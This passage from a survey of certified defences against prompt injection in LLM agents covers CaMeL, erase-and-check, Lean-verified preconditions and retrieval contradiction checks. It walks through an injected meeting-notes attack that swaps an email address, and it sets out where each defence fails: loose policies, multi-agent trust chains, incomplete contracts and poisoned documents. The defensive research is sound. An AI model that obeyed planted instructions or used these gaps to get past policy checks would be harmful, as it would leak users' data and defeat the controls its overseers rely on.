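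Suppose a user asks the agent to send a budget file to the person named in some meeting notes. An attacker has edited the notes, adding an order to delete all files and replacing the person's address with the attacker's own. The order has no effect, because the plan contains no deletion and the quarantined model, which reads the notes, can't use tools. The false address is more dangerous, since the quarantined model's task is to extract an address and it may return this one. But the interpreter has recorded that the address came from the notes, so a policy against sending the file to addresses from untrusted sources will stop the email. If the policy instead accepts any address in the notes, the file goes to the attacker.

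The guarantee has this form:

**for every text in the untrusted data, every tool call follows the plan and satisfies the policy**

The perturbation set has no limit on length, wording or language, but in exchange the postcondition does not cover whether the agent's answers are true. If the user asks for a summary of the notes, the attacker can still make the quarantined model produce a false one.

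*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks with planted attacks, with comparable task performance. On the same benchmark, *Can CaMeLs Talk?* reports much better security than three simpler defences, with a modest loss of usefulness. Of these defences, spotlighting marks the untrusted text, prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after it, and the third restricts which tools the agent may use. An attack that succeeds despite CaMeL doesn't refute the guarantee if the policy allowed the tool calls involved.

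The guarantee depends on several trusted parts. The interpreter must be free of relevant bugs, the records of where data came from must be accurate, and someone has to write a policy that forbids the harmful calls without blocking the useful ones. The privileged model must also turn the request into a suitable plan, which the design does not guarantee. The design does not protect against a malicious user, because it treats the user's request as trusted.

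Trusted and untrusted text are harder to keep apart in systems with several agents. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* considers an attacker who plants instructions in a database and reaches a second agent through the first. If the second agent treats the first one's message as a trusted request, the planted instructions can enter its plan, and the guarantee's premise no longer holds.

### A wider perturbation set for a weaker promise

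CaMeL can allow any text because a program can check a tool call without understanding the text that led to it. The other guarantees promise something about content, and they give the attacker much less freedom:

| Guarantee | What the attacker may do | What the proof establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Certified edit of the two-layer transformer | Add noise too small to change a token | The removed skill stays absent |
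| Erase-and-check | Add up to d tokens to a harmful prompt | The system flags the prompt, if the filter flags the original |
| CaMeL | Write anything in the untrusted data | Every tool call follows the plan and the policy |

Available methods tend to offer either a wide perturbation set or a strong postcondition, but no theorem requires this trade-off. A defender can have both where a program can check the content itself. Priami (2026), in *GenOS*, gives the example of code generation. A language model proposes programs, and a checker accepts only those it can verify against a formal contract. If the checker is sound, every accepted program satisfies the contract, whatever the prompt contained and even if an attacker controls the model.

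The contract still has to be complete. Priami compares sorting programs that return a sorted copy of a list with others that also rearrange the original. A contract that covers only the returned list accepts both kinds, and only a check on the original list can tell them apart. Replacing a sound checker with tests weakens the guarantee, because a wrong program can pass the tests. A sound checker may also reject correct programs, so an attacker can still try to prevent the system from producing anything.

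*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) applies the same idea to agents. Before an agent acts on a file, the theorem prover Lean checks that the action meets written preconditions. In a controlled test, this check blocked 67% of injected unsafe actions, compared with 28% for a list of forbidden patterns and a target of 95%. It blocked no legitimate actions. The unsafe actions it missed got through because the preconditions lacked the clauses that would have ruled them out, not because the proofs were faulty. An engineer can identify the missing clauses from the log and add them, but the next attacker may find another omission.

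### Paraphrases and retrieved documents

Operators often want a weaker kind of stability, in which two prompts with the same meaning lead to the same kind of result. Priami's method measures this for each model by sampling its answers to both prompts, sorting them into classes, and bounding how much the class probabilities differ between the prompts. With two classes, such as "accepted" and "rejected", and 100 pairs of prompts, his formula requires about 7,700 answers per prompt, or about 1.5 million in total, to estimate every difference to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. The result covers only those 100 pairs, not other paraphrases an attacker could write.

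Koomullil tested whether edits that change a text's meaning also change its embedding more than edits that preserve the meaning. This held for 98–100% of long paragraphs but only 20–30% of short adversarial queries. In a short text, one word can carry most of the meaning, which may be why short prompts are harder to certify this way.

A third check in the same work applies to answers based on retrieved documents. Models split the answer into separate claims and judge whether the documents support or contradict each one. The system blocks the answer if the combined weight of the contradicted claims is too high. On altered questions from HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset, it caught every inserted contradiction and wrongly blocked 6.4% of the other answers. A simpler method based on embedding similarity had to wrongly block at least 26.6% of those answers to catch every contradiction.

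Lean proves that the blocking rule follows from the judgements, but it can't prove that the judgements are right. Koomullil lists the judgements among the certificate's assumptions. The check also compares the answer only with the retrieved documents. If an attacker has corrupted those documents and the answer repeats their content, the check finds no contradiction and the false answer passes.
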